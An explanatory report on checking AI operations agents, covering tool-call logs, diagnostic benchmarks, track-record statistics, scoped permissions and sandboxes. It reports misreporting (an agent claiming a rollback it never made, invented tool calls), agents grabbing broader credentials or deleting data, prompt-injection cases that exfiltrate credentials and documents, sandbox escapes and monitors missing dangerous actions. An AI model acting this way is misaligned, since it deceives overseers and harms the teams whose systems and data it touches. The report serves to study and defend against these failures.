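| Record | What it contains | What an engineer can learn from it |
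|---|---|---|
| The agent's account of its work | "Rolled back the faulty release. Latency is normal." | What the agent claims |
| The log of tool calls | A refused rollback, a restart and one latency check 20 seconds later | The rollback never happened |
| The evidence behind the diagnosis | A memory graph and the time of the release, but nothing about the cache | The agent named the right cause without confirming it |
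| Independent measurements of the service | Normal response times for 50 minutes, then another slowdown | The repair didn't last |

An engineer who saw only the first and last records could reach the harmful conclusion that the release can't have caused the slowdown, because the agent seemed to have rolled it back and the slowdown returned anyway. The engineer could correct this mistake by reading one line in the log of tool calls.

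The harness has to write this log, because a model can make up tool calls when it reports what it did. Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* describes a test run that mistakenly started without any tools for querying data. The agent said it would query metrics and logs, invented the queries and their results, and produced a confident root-cause analysis. A log written by the harness would have contained no queries.

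Teams can collect such a log with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for observability data. It records each step as a span, with a start time, an end time and details such as the command and its result. All the spans in one investigation share a trace ID, and each span carries the ID of the step that started it. In the payment example, the investigation would be the top span, with the refused rollback, the restart and the latency check beneath it. If the harness sends the trace ID with its requests and the services record it, an engineer can follow a restart from the agent's request to the pod that stopped. But the trace doesn't show whether the agent used a result, or whether the restart made payments faster.

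The independent measurements have to continue for longer than the fault takes to return, which is why Incident-Arena restarts a service or triggers the fault again before it counts a repair as successful. The measurements should also come from a system that the agent can't change. Even then, the agent may not have caused the recovery, since a surge of resent requests can subside on its own.

Google's *AI in SRE* says the company requires its agents to log their "chain of thought", including the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. An engineer can check the signals against the log of tool calls. The reasons are harder to check because they are still the agent's own account, even if it writes them before it acts.

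### Right answers from unfinished investigations

An agent can name the right cause without having checked it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark dates from March, and citations of it give different figures. The current version has 754 cases covering 57 kinds of fault and tests eleven models.

Wang and colleagues caused faults in two demonstration applications on a live Kubernetes cluster, an online shop with 11 services and a train-booking system with 41. For each fault, they recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. AI agents query these recordings as if the system were live, so they all investigate the same incident. Each agent then names the faulty component and the kind of fault.

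The benchmark also scores the investigation. For each case, annotators listed the facts that connect the symptom to the cause, about three on average, and allowed for alternative routes from symptom to cause. An investigation reaches evidence closure if the agent's tool calls returned every fact on at least one route, even if the agent didn't mention those facts or misinterpreted them.

One case involves the shop's currency service. Kubernetes sends a service's traffic to pods whose labels match the service's selector. Here the selector requires a "production" label that the pods lack, so the traffic has nowhere to go. The annotators listed four facts:

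- A: the service has no pods to send traffic to
- B: the selector requires the label
- C: the pods don't have it
- D: the application's configuration file shows both the selector and the pods' labels

Closure requires **A and (D or (B and C))**. An agent that has seen only A and B can correctly guess that the labels don't match, but it hasn't looked at the pods' labels, so its closure score is 0. Its coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, because A counts as 1 and the better of the two routes, B and C, is half finished.

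The best models diagnosed 78% of cases correctly on the shop (GLM-5.1) and 68% on the train-booking system (GPT-5). GPT-5 also got 68% right on the shop, where its results divide as follows:

| GPT-5 on the shop | Complete evidence | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 35% | 33% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 4% | 28% |

Almost half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on the shop lacked complete evidence. On the train-booking system, it made a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 29.4% of all cases.

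The annotators might have missed some valid routes, so Wang and colleagues checked 100 such investigations by three of the models. In 73, the agent saw a telling error message or event and stopped without tracing it to its source. In 22, the agent guessed while the evidence still fitted other explanations. In only five cases, the agent had established the cause by a route that the annotators hadn't listed.

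The missing facts can matter for the repair. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a service was using the wrong port to reach its database. It had seen the connection fail at port 34001 but never looked up the database's actual port, 3306, which is needed to correct the setting. In another case, the agent correctly blamed a delay in the shop's code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

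Evidence closure is a demanding standard, though. An experienced engineer may be right to act on a familiar error message without tracing it further. The test also made guessing easier than it would be in production, because the agents chose from lists of components and fault types and their final answer had no place for evidence. None of the eleven models is among the strongest available now, and newer ones may investigate more thoroughly.

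### Why evidence and conclusions need separate checks

A diagnosis is more likely to be correct when the evidence is complete, meaning that the agent has every necessary fact, but its reliability still depends on the model. Going by Wang and colleagues' figures for the shop, GPT-5's diagnosis was correct in about 90% of the investigations with complete evidence and 54% of the others. For Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, the shares were about 60% and 20%.

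Agents with good evidence still made several kinds of mistakes. Some saw a database error in an application's log and blamed the application, when the fault was in a database that many services share. An agent can also create misleading evidence. For example, it might test a connection on the wrong port and treat the failure as a symptom of the outage.

An engineer who reviews a diagnosis has to find out whether the agent looked at enough evidence and whether its conclusion follows from that evidence. The engineer can't judge either from the number of steps in the log. Qwen3-8B took nearly 16 steps per case on the shop, but 45% of its tool calls repeated earlier ones, and it reached closure in only 19% of cases. GPT-5 took fewer than six steps per case and reached closure in 39%.

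On-call engineers can't calculate evidence closure during an incident, because it depends on a list of facts that Wang and colleagues' annotators made when they already knew the cause. Engineers can still ask which other explanations the evidence leaves open. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records those explanations.

JustDiag breaks each hypothesis into claims that the evidence can support or contradict. Specialised agents investigate the claims and return one of three verdicts: supports, contradicts or insufficient. The system ranks the hypotheses by this score:

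**Score = number of supporting verdicts − number of contradicting verdicts**

In the payment incident, one hypothesis might be that the new release filled the memory. Suppose the evidence supports its claims that memory began to climb after the release and before traffic did. A third claim, that the cache has no size limit, is marked "insufficient" because the agents can't read the code. This hypothesis scores 2. The rival hypothesis is that a surge in traffic filled the memory. The evidence supports the claim that traffic rose but contradicts the claim that it rose before memory did, so this hypothesis scores 1 − 1 = 0. JustDiag would rank the first hypothesis higher and could list the cache limit among the next checks. Bi and colleagues stress that the score isn't a probability.

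The system can also leave a case open. It marks each case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. A stalled case still comes with a leading hypothesis, the alternatives and the conflicts between them.

Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents against a version without this record. JustDiag scored 57.7 for its final answers, compared with 51.0 for the other version, and 50.5 for its investigations, compared with 44.0. The version without the record marked 65 of the 66 incidents as resolved, while JustDiag marked 61 as resolved, one as provisionally resolved and three as stalled. JustDiag took about 45% longer and used about 42% more tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. It left only three or four more cases open, so an engineer would still see "resolved" on more than nine in ten incidents.

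The JustDiag experiments cover the quality of its answers and records, the contribution of its parts, the choice of settings and the value of leaving cases open. They did not test it on users. An engineer who sees that the evidence contradicts a claim may well become more careful about the repair, but testing this would require a different experiment.

### Do better records change what people do?

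The experiments from earlier sections had mixed results, and most of them took place outside operations. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment had a very clear track record to judge by, but still changed their beliefs too little. Most of Dzindolet and colleagues' students ignored an automated aid even after learning that it was more accurate than they were. An accurate reliability figure can therefore fail to change people's behaviour, even when it favours the agent.

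In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations didn't help participants recognise right answers. Engineers who used Log-Insight, however, valued being able to check its figures against the logs. The difference may be that an engineer can test a figure against its source but can only judge how convincing an explanation seems. The engineers were explaining why they became willing to use the system, so their comments don't show that they caught more of its mistakes.

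A display also has to measure the right thing, unlike ARGUS's confidence label, which reflected only how well the tools had worked.

None of these experiments showed on-call engineers an agent's trace, or its failure rate on the kind of repair they were reviewing, and then recorded which repairs they accepted. Such an experiment would need to include good repairs as well as bad ones. With only bad repairs, a display that scared engineers into rejecting everything would look like a success.

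JustDiag averaged about 34 calls per incident, and few engineers will have time to read through that many in the middle of the night. They are more likely to check a report that links each claim to the query behind it.

### What a clean record can prove

A track record is easier to read than a trace, but people can easily take it to prove more than it does. Suppose an agent restarts a service 30 times and every restart works. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the record is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. For *n* independent runs without a failure, the general formula is:

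**Highest compatible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

With 300 clean runs, the highest failure rate compatible with the record falls to about 1%. For a clean record, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit and is easier to do during a meeting. A single failure raises the limit considerably when the record is short, from 9.5% to about 15% for 30 runs.

These limits are the highest failure rates that fit the record, not the most likely ones. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would estimate, after 30 clean runs, a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) that the next run fails. That estimate is good enough for restarting a test server, since anyone can restart it again. If a failure would destroy data, the team should plan for the 10% limit.

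The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that someone would have noticed a failure. If one outage sets off 30 alarms and the agent explains them all correctly, that counts as only one independent success. If the team notices only half of all failures, 30 apparently clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 19%. A track record should therefore come from measurements of the service taken long enough after the repair for a failure to show, not from the agent's closing messages.

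Human approval can also make an agent's record look cleaner. Google requires a person to approve its agents' actions at first, and gives the agents more autonomy later. If engineers refuse an agent's bad proposals while approval is required, those proposals do no harm and the record of outcomes looks excellent. The team should therefore count all the agent's proposals, including those that engineers refused.

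A team also needs a separate record for each type of task. Suppose an agent has 300 clean runs, 290 of them restarts and ten of them database changes. The 1% limit on its overall failure rate doesn't apply to the database changes, where ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 averaged 68% accuracy in diagnosing faults on the train-booking system, but it correctly diagnosed 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which were performance problems.

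The same action can also carry different risks at different times. Google gives the example of draining a cell, which means taking a group of servers out of use by directing traffic elsewhere. This may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk when traffic in the region is at its peak. Even a hundred successful drains during quiet periods are therefore weak evidence that a drain at peak traffic will be safe.

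Overreach also needs a separate record. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

### When to start counting again

A track record describes an agent as it was, and the agent may have changed since. *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the organisation behind Kubernetes, describes supposedly autonomous systems in which the prompt was different last Tuesday, the model version changed on Thursday, and nobody saved the input. A team in that position can't reproduce an old result or tell which successes belong to its current agent. Every entry in the record should therefore include the versions of the model, prompt and tools.

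An agent's performance can change a great deal even when its model stays the same. Wang and colleagues kept GLM-5.1 as the model but replaced a simple ReAct loop with the Codex harness. On the train-booking system, correct diagnoses rose from 55% to 67% of cases and evidence closure from 38% to 81%. Changes meant as improvements can also reduce accuracy. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received three examples of successful past investigations with each case, its accuracy rose from 76% to 83% on the shop but fell from 63% to 55% on the train-booking system.

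The system the agent looks after also changes. With the same harness and tools, GLM-5.1 diagnosed 78% of faults on the shop but 53% on the train-booking system. A company that adds dozens of services or moves to a shared database may make its agent's job harder without meaning to.

A new version usually has a lot in common with the old one, so after a change a team could keep its record but count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If it has 300 clean runs and decides after a model change to count each as a tenth, it has the equivalent of 30, and the highest failure rate compatible with the record rises from 1% to almost 10%. The fraction is a judgement, and it should be smaller for bigger changes.

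A team can test how much weight an agent's track record deserves after a change. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by running the same tasks before and after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instructions, reordering the fields in a tool's output or renaming a parameter. They divide the success rate after the change by the rate before it, and cap the result at 1. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60% when its instructions are reworded, its robustness is 0.75, and its record deserves little weight after a larger change.

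Recorded incidents would make such tests quicker. An agent that restarts one service a day needs about ten months to reach 300 runs, and its vendor may release several models in that time. A team with recordings like Wang and colleagues' could test a new model on last year's incidents before it handles a live one. But the recordings only test diagnosis, because a recorded system doesn't respond to repairs. The new model would still have to build its record on repairs in a test environment or in production.

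### Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, uses an agent to investigate its production alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the system works. Triage here means finding out whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected.

At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

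The agent's reports meet some of the requirements described above. The system logs every step, and each claim in a report links to the query that produced it. In an earlier incident, the agent matched every error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. This suggested that the cause wasn't a general shortage of capacity, and an engineer could check the finding by running the query again. But the links cover only what the agent examined. As with the ARGUS report on the missing program, an engineer also needs to know what the agent couldn't see.

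The team gives the agent read-only credentials for AWS accounts, so it can't use them to repair anything. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and Somarouthu writes that the team can put controls on the rest. Engineers make the final decision on an incident and review the playbooks the agent drafts after new kinds of incident.

These measurements describe the agent's speed and behaviour, not its accuracy. Somarouthu comes closest, mentioning hundreds of corrections from engineers and thousands of completed runs. The ratio of the two isn't an error rate, because engineers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and one correction may prevent the same mistake in many later runs.

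The corrections also keep changing the agent. The system adds each one to all future sessions and stores past investigations for the agent to search. The team's experience in the spring may therefore have been with a rather different agent from the one it had in August. These changes probably help on the whole, but past examples made some of Wang and colleagues' agents worse, and Somarouthu acknowledges that the process has failed before. At one point, the step that captures lessons accepted whatever text was pending.

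For difficult judgements, the system consults models from three providers and gathers more evidence when they disagree. This is sensible, but agreement between the models should offer little reassurance. The three models Kaddour and colleagues tested usually agreed on whether a coding agent would succeed but were usually wrong.

Kiro's owner also has a commercial interest in Somarouthu's account, since the agent runs on the command-line tool that Kiro offers to customers. Other teams can adopt the read-only credentials and the linked queries without relying on that account of how well the agent performs. To judge how often the agent is right, they would need to compare its diagnosis on each ticket with the cause engineers eventually confirmed.

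## What can scoped permissions do, and what can they not do?

A scoped permission is an enforced limit on which actions an agent may take, on which objects and in which environment. Kiro's agent has read-only credentials, so it can't delete a database, no matter how wrong its diagnosis is. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's skill or on anyone reading its track record.

The principle behind it, least privilege, is much older than AI agents. A person or program should get only the access that the current job needs. A rule that leaves out the action, the object or the environment usually allows more than its author had in mind:

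| What the rule fixes | Example | What the agent could still do by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Restart services | Restart the production database |
| Action and object | Restart the payment service | Restart it in production on the busiest day of the year |
| Action, object and environment | Restart the payment service in staging | Restart it over and over |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds finer limits on the details of a request, how much data a tool returns, and how much authority an agent can pass to a second agent that it starts for part of the job. The details of a request matter because an agent can shut down a service with a harmless-sounding tool that sets how many copies of the service are running, simply by setting the number to zero.

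### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can write "do not touch production" in the agent's instructions, or it can give the agent a credential that production rejects. The instruction works only if the model takes it into account every time it chooses an action. In 56 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the harness had removed the instruction from the model's context while shortening a long session, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix. With the credential, production's own software checks each request, regardless of the model's reasoning.

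*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested written instructions and an enforced limit on three coding agents. The instructions were a 278-word rules file in the project folder. The enforced limit was a gate, a filter with no model in it that blocked and logged forbidden requests to a mock service. The agents faced temptations such as an old route marked "do not use", or an expired password stored near a much more powerful one. Agents tried something forbidden in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate stopped every forbidden request.

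Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file made agents more careful. Also, because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, no agent at three of the four boundaries faced the temptation with the rules file but without the gate. In runs with a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times out of 45.

The file also did some harm, because one of its rules conflicted with the tasks. Codex followed the rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores barely changed. Instructions are still useful for expressing preferences that are hard to enforce, such as "try a rollback before a restart", but they aren't reliable enough to prevent actions that must never happen.

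### Which measure stops which mistake

Most agent products offer several kinds of control. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 products. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while working, and 14 let users write rules. Some of those rules are only plain-language instructions, which Wang, Li and Tian compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

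Read-only access stops an agent from acting on a wrong diagnosis, but reading can still expose passwords or customer data, and nobody can undo that.

Separate credentials for each environment stop a staging job from reaching production. If the credentials are also short-lived, an agent that finds one in an old file a month later can't use it. The agent can also work without ever holding the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this setup in the web version of Claude Code. To upload code, the agent sends a request to a separate program, which attaches the real credential only after checking that the agent is changing the permitted branch.

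A list of allowed commands stops an agent from running a command nobody anticipated, but another allowed command can often do the same thing. An agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. In 52 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a filter checked the text of a command but missed what the command would do. People also write lists that are far too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A narrower list would allow whole operations, such as "restart this service", without letting the agent write its own code.

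Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the setting off. It stops a single mistaken request, but not an agent whose credential can also change the setting. People also switch it off themselves, as in one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, where a Cursor user disabled it so that an agent could tidy up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Delayed deletion, which Railway extended after the PocketOS incident, lets people reverse a mistake if they notice it in time.

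Backups let a team recover from deletions that other safeguards fail to prevent. They help only if the same mistake can't delete them too, so the team should keep a copy in a separate account that the agent never gets credentials for. The team should also practise restoring it.

Teams can also separate planning from execution. An agent with read-only access writes a plan for a change, and a separate program with write access carries out only that plan. Terraform supports this by saving a plan that lists every resource it would create, alter or destroy. Such a plan stops an agent from improvising halfway through and gives a reviewer a list of effects instead of a command. At DataTalks.Club, the plan would have listed the live course site among the resources to destroy, but somebody would still have had to read it.

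### What Anthropic's 84% counts

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system blocks any action outside set limits. Claude Code's sandbox restricts which folders a command can change and which internet addresses it can contact, and the same limits apply to any program the command starts. The agent works within those limits without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that this cut approval prompts by 84%.

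The figure comes from Anthropic's own internal use, which *How we contain Claude across products* doesn't mention when it repeats the figure. More importantly, it measures how many permission prompts were avoided, not how many accidents were. Switching the prompts off would eliminate them all without making the agent any safer. The reduction is good news only because the operating system still enforces the limits when nobody is asked, and Anthropic hasn't published how many harmful actions those limits stopped.

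The limits also have gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude Code's built-in file tools and its connections to other services run outside it. This matters in operations, where the agent's job is usually to change something outside the sandbox. An agent that restarts cloud services must be able to send requests to the cloud provider, where its credential's permissions limit what it can do.

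### One staging task with two tokens

Suppose staging and production share a storage quota, and the staging database needs more space than is left. An engineer asks an agent to free some up. A broad token would let the agent list, enlarge and delete any storage volume in the account, while a narrow one would let it do so only in staging.

| Step | With the broad token | With the narrow token |
|---|---|---|
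| 1. The agent lists the volumes | It sees 40, from staging and production | It sees 12, all from staging |
| 2. It looks for one that nobody needs | It picks "payments-old", which holds production refund records | It picks "payments-old-test", which holds a colleague's test data |
| 3. It asks the provider to delete the volume | The provider deletes it | The provider deletes it |
| 4. It reports back | "Freed 200 GB of unused storage" | "Freed 200 GB of unused storage" |
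| 5. Someone discovers the mistake | Refunds stop while the team restores the records from a backup | The colleague spends an afternoon rebuilding the data |

Both times, the agent mistakenly assumed from a volume's name that nobody used it, and its report was equally wrong, but the damage was different.

If the narrow token also disallowed deletion, the provider would refuse the request in step 3 and the colleague's data would survive. But the agent might then be unable to finish, because deleting something is the obvious way to free space. It might also look for another way to get access, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. The narrow token protects production only if the agent can't get a broader one.

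### A simple model of expected loss

The same comparison works for a year of actions:

**Expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × chance that nothing stops it × average damage within reach**

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year, one in 1,000 is harmful, and review stops half of the harmful ones. That leaves five harmful actions a year. If each takes 200 hours to repair, the expected loss is 1,000 hours of work a year.

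| | Chance of harm | Chance that nothing stops it | Average damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Broad token, agent half as likely to err | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 200 hours | 500 hours |
| Broad token, better review | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Narrow token | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 4 hours | 20 hours |

The narrow token lowers the average damage from harmful actions, but the agent chooses them exactly as often as before. Part of the drop comes from harmful requests that the provider now refuses, which count here as causing no damage.

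The narrow token also reduces the harm from overconfidence. Suppose the team believes that only one action in 10,000 is harmful. With the broad token, it expects to lose 100 hours but loses 1,000. With the narrow token, it expects to lose two hours but loses 20. The team underestimates the loss by a factor of ten in both cases, but the unexpected loss falls from 900 hours to 18.

The model treats each action as separate, which makes the agent look better than it is. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Venkata, an operations engineer, who warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then act on it repeatedly. An agent that has misdiagnosed an outage might take ten harmful actions in a row. A limit on how often it may repeat an action would help.

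### What automated review adds

A screening model affects a different part of the formula, the chance that nothing stops a harmful action. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, and in Anthropic's own test it missed 17% of the harmful actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on a harder set of 128 operations requests that left unclear how far the agent could go. There, it missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

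Part of the difference arises because some actions are never screened. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without screening, on the grounds that people can review those edits later. In the stress test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were such edits. For example, when the usual command wasn't available, agents got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. But the screening model also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it screened, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

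The test dates from April, and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since. The requests were also deliberately vague, so 81% doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary work. Still, a team can't easily tell whether its own miss rate is closer to 17% or 81%. With the ten harmful actions in the example and a broad token, the loss would be 340 hours at a 17% miss rate and 1,620 hours at 81%. With the narrow token, it would be about 7 and 32 hours. Scoping therefore limits the harm from misjudging the reviewer as well as the agent.

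### What narrow access costs

An agent can't diagnose faults in systems it can't observe, which is why ARGUS missed a cause that lay in AWS. The obvious remedy is to give agents broad read access but little write access, and Zhao and colleagues argue for keeping the two separate. Their example is a service mesh, the layer that carries traffic between services. It shows engineers where requests are failing, but the same controls can also redirect the traffic.

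Giving an agent broad read access also carries risk. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that hid a request to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request appeared to come from the employee, safeguards that look for unwanted actions had nothing to detect. A company that lets an agent read widely should keep credentials where the agent can't read them and restrict where it can send data.

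Isolating an agent can also hide it from its supervisors. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files. Customers' security teams found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets them collect logs afterwards but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

#### Harm within the rules

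Permitted actions can still do damage. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to run a database migration, a routine change to the database's structure. The command is exactly what the user requested, and auto mode allows it, but it also deletes three tables. The paper proposes a system that bases approval on a short report of what the command changed. The report shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the system blocks the command, and the agent then makes a backup and runs only the migration. This works for a database that fits in a sandbox, but it's harder to rehearse what a restart will do to live traffic.

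A permission can also cover more than its author realises. Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Every part of the sandbox behaved as designed. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting permission to use everything the address offers.

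And scoping does nothing for the quality of a permitted repair, such as restarting the payment service without fixing its cache.

#### The work of keeping rules right

Somebody has to write the permission rules and keep them current, and it's hard to know in advance what an agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable".

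Strict rules block some legitimate work. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security layer that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 of them at its strictest. During an outage, a wrongly blocked repair adds minutes of downtime. Frustrated users also tend to remove the limit. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and that repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox pushed people to disable the sandbox. Users also loosen rules gradually by clicking "always allow". Wang, Li and Tian point out that each click widens the agent's access, and that no product they reviewed had a principled way of narrowing it again.

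A model could write the rules instead. In *Progent* (2025), a model drafts a policy for each task, then checks after a tool call whether the result justifies changing the policy. This saves people work and keeps access close to what the task needs, but the limit depends partly on a model's judgement. Wang, Li and Tian cite another system whose automatically written rules captured only 71% of the necessary restrictions. Asking users to write the rules may not be better, since most participants in Yan's experiment put off the decision by choosing "ask".

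#### False reassurance

A team that trusts the limits it has set on an agent may stop looking for holes in them. Dhuri built an experiment about boundaries and still left four companies' API keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, though no agent misused another company's key. The big AI companies have made similar mistakes. TechTarget describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test sandbox in July through an unknown software flaw, and how Moonshot's Kimi K3 found an internet connection that its testers hadn't meant to leave open. These incidents show that even specialists can be wrong about what an agent can reach, but they happened in tests of difficult tasks such as hacking, so they don't show how often an operations agent would escape.

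A small gap in the permissions can greatly increase the average damage. If a forgotten credential lets 2% of the harmful actions in the example reach production, the average nearly doubles, from 4 hours to 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 200 = 7.9 hours.

Limits can also change people's behaviour. Anthropic says that a tight boundary lets a company relax its oversight, which is reasonable and one reason to set such a boundary. Suppose the team with the narrow token stops reviewing actions and gives the agent five times as much work. The expected loss becomes 50,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 4 = 200 hours, ten times what it was. That is still far below the 1,000 hours with the broad token, so the team may have made a good trade, but it should know that it has accepted a higher expected loss in return for less reviewing and more work from the agent.

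### Widening an agent's authority in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. The directorate also advises increasing agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

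In operations, the stages might look like this:

| What the agent may do | What the team should see before going further |
|---|---|
| Read metrics, logs and configuration | Diagnoses that match the causes engineers later confirm |
| Propose repairs for an engineer to run | Good proposals, counting the ones that engineers refused |
| Make repairs in staging | Repairs that last, with no attempts to go beyond the task |
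| Make one kind of reversible change to one production service | A long record of that change, including at busy times |
| Make the same change to more services | A separate record for each kind of service |

The table doesn't include deleting production data, which many teams may never need an agent to do. A table like this should have a third column for a date, because the agent should go back a stage when the model is new or the service has been redesigned. Access should also lapse by default. The six agencies warn about systems that check permissions once at start-up and keep relying on that result.

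Each decision to loosen an agent's permissions should rest on the outcomes of its past actions. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding tool that relaxes its checks on low-risk plans for a simulated user who approves 95% of requests, while still requiring a check for changes to security-sensitive files. Keeping that firm limit is sensible, but a high approval rate may reflect the user's habits more than the agent's reliability.

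Zhao and colleagues rank the evidence for operations agents, with benchmarks at the bottom, replays of real incidents and trials with users in the middle, and controlled comparisons in production at the top. Of the two systems in their survey that could make changes, one was tested in a user study and the other in test environments. Neither had a controlled comparison showing that services recovered faster or suffered less damage.

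Companies are already giving agents more access without that evidence. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, something it would have rejected a year earlier. It argues that the downsides of not using capable agents have grown too. Such access may be right for a company with its own security engineers and close knowledge of the model, but it goes far beyond the agencies' "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

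### Do limits make people's expectations more accurate?

Scoped permissions limit the damage from overconfidence, but they may not reduce the overconfidence itself. Dhuri counted forbidden requests, Zhong and colleagues counted interruptions and recovered mistakes, and Anthropic counted prompts. None of them asked people how reliable they thought the agent was before and after the limits took effect.

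Scoped permissions could plausibly have an effect in either direction. An enforced limit can produce useful evidence because the attempts it blocks can be counted. All five forbidden attempts in Dhuri's experiment came from the same agent, OpenCode with DeepSeek. A team with that gate's log would learn which agent to watch without losing anything.

But a limit that works silently can make an agent look more careful than it is. Wang, Li and Tian make the related point that users can't calibrate their trust when they can't see the safeguards. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions in 10,000, the provider refuses eight, and nobody reads the refusals. The engineers see two harmful actions and conclude the rate is one in 5,000, when it is really one in 1,000. If they widen the agent's access on that basis, they will get five times as many harmful actions as they expect, and each could do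 more damage.

An experiment could settle which effect is stronger. Engineers would supervise the same agent under the same limits, but only half would see the requests that the limits refused. All of them would then forecast how often the agent would do something harmful with wider access, and researchers would compare the forecasts with what it did in a test environment.
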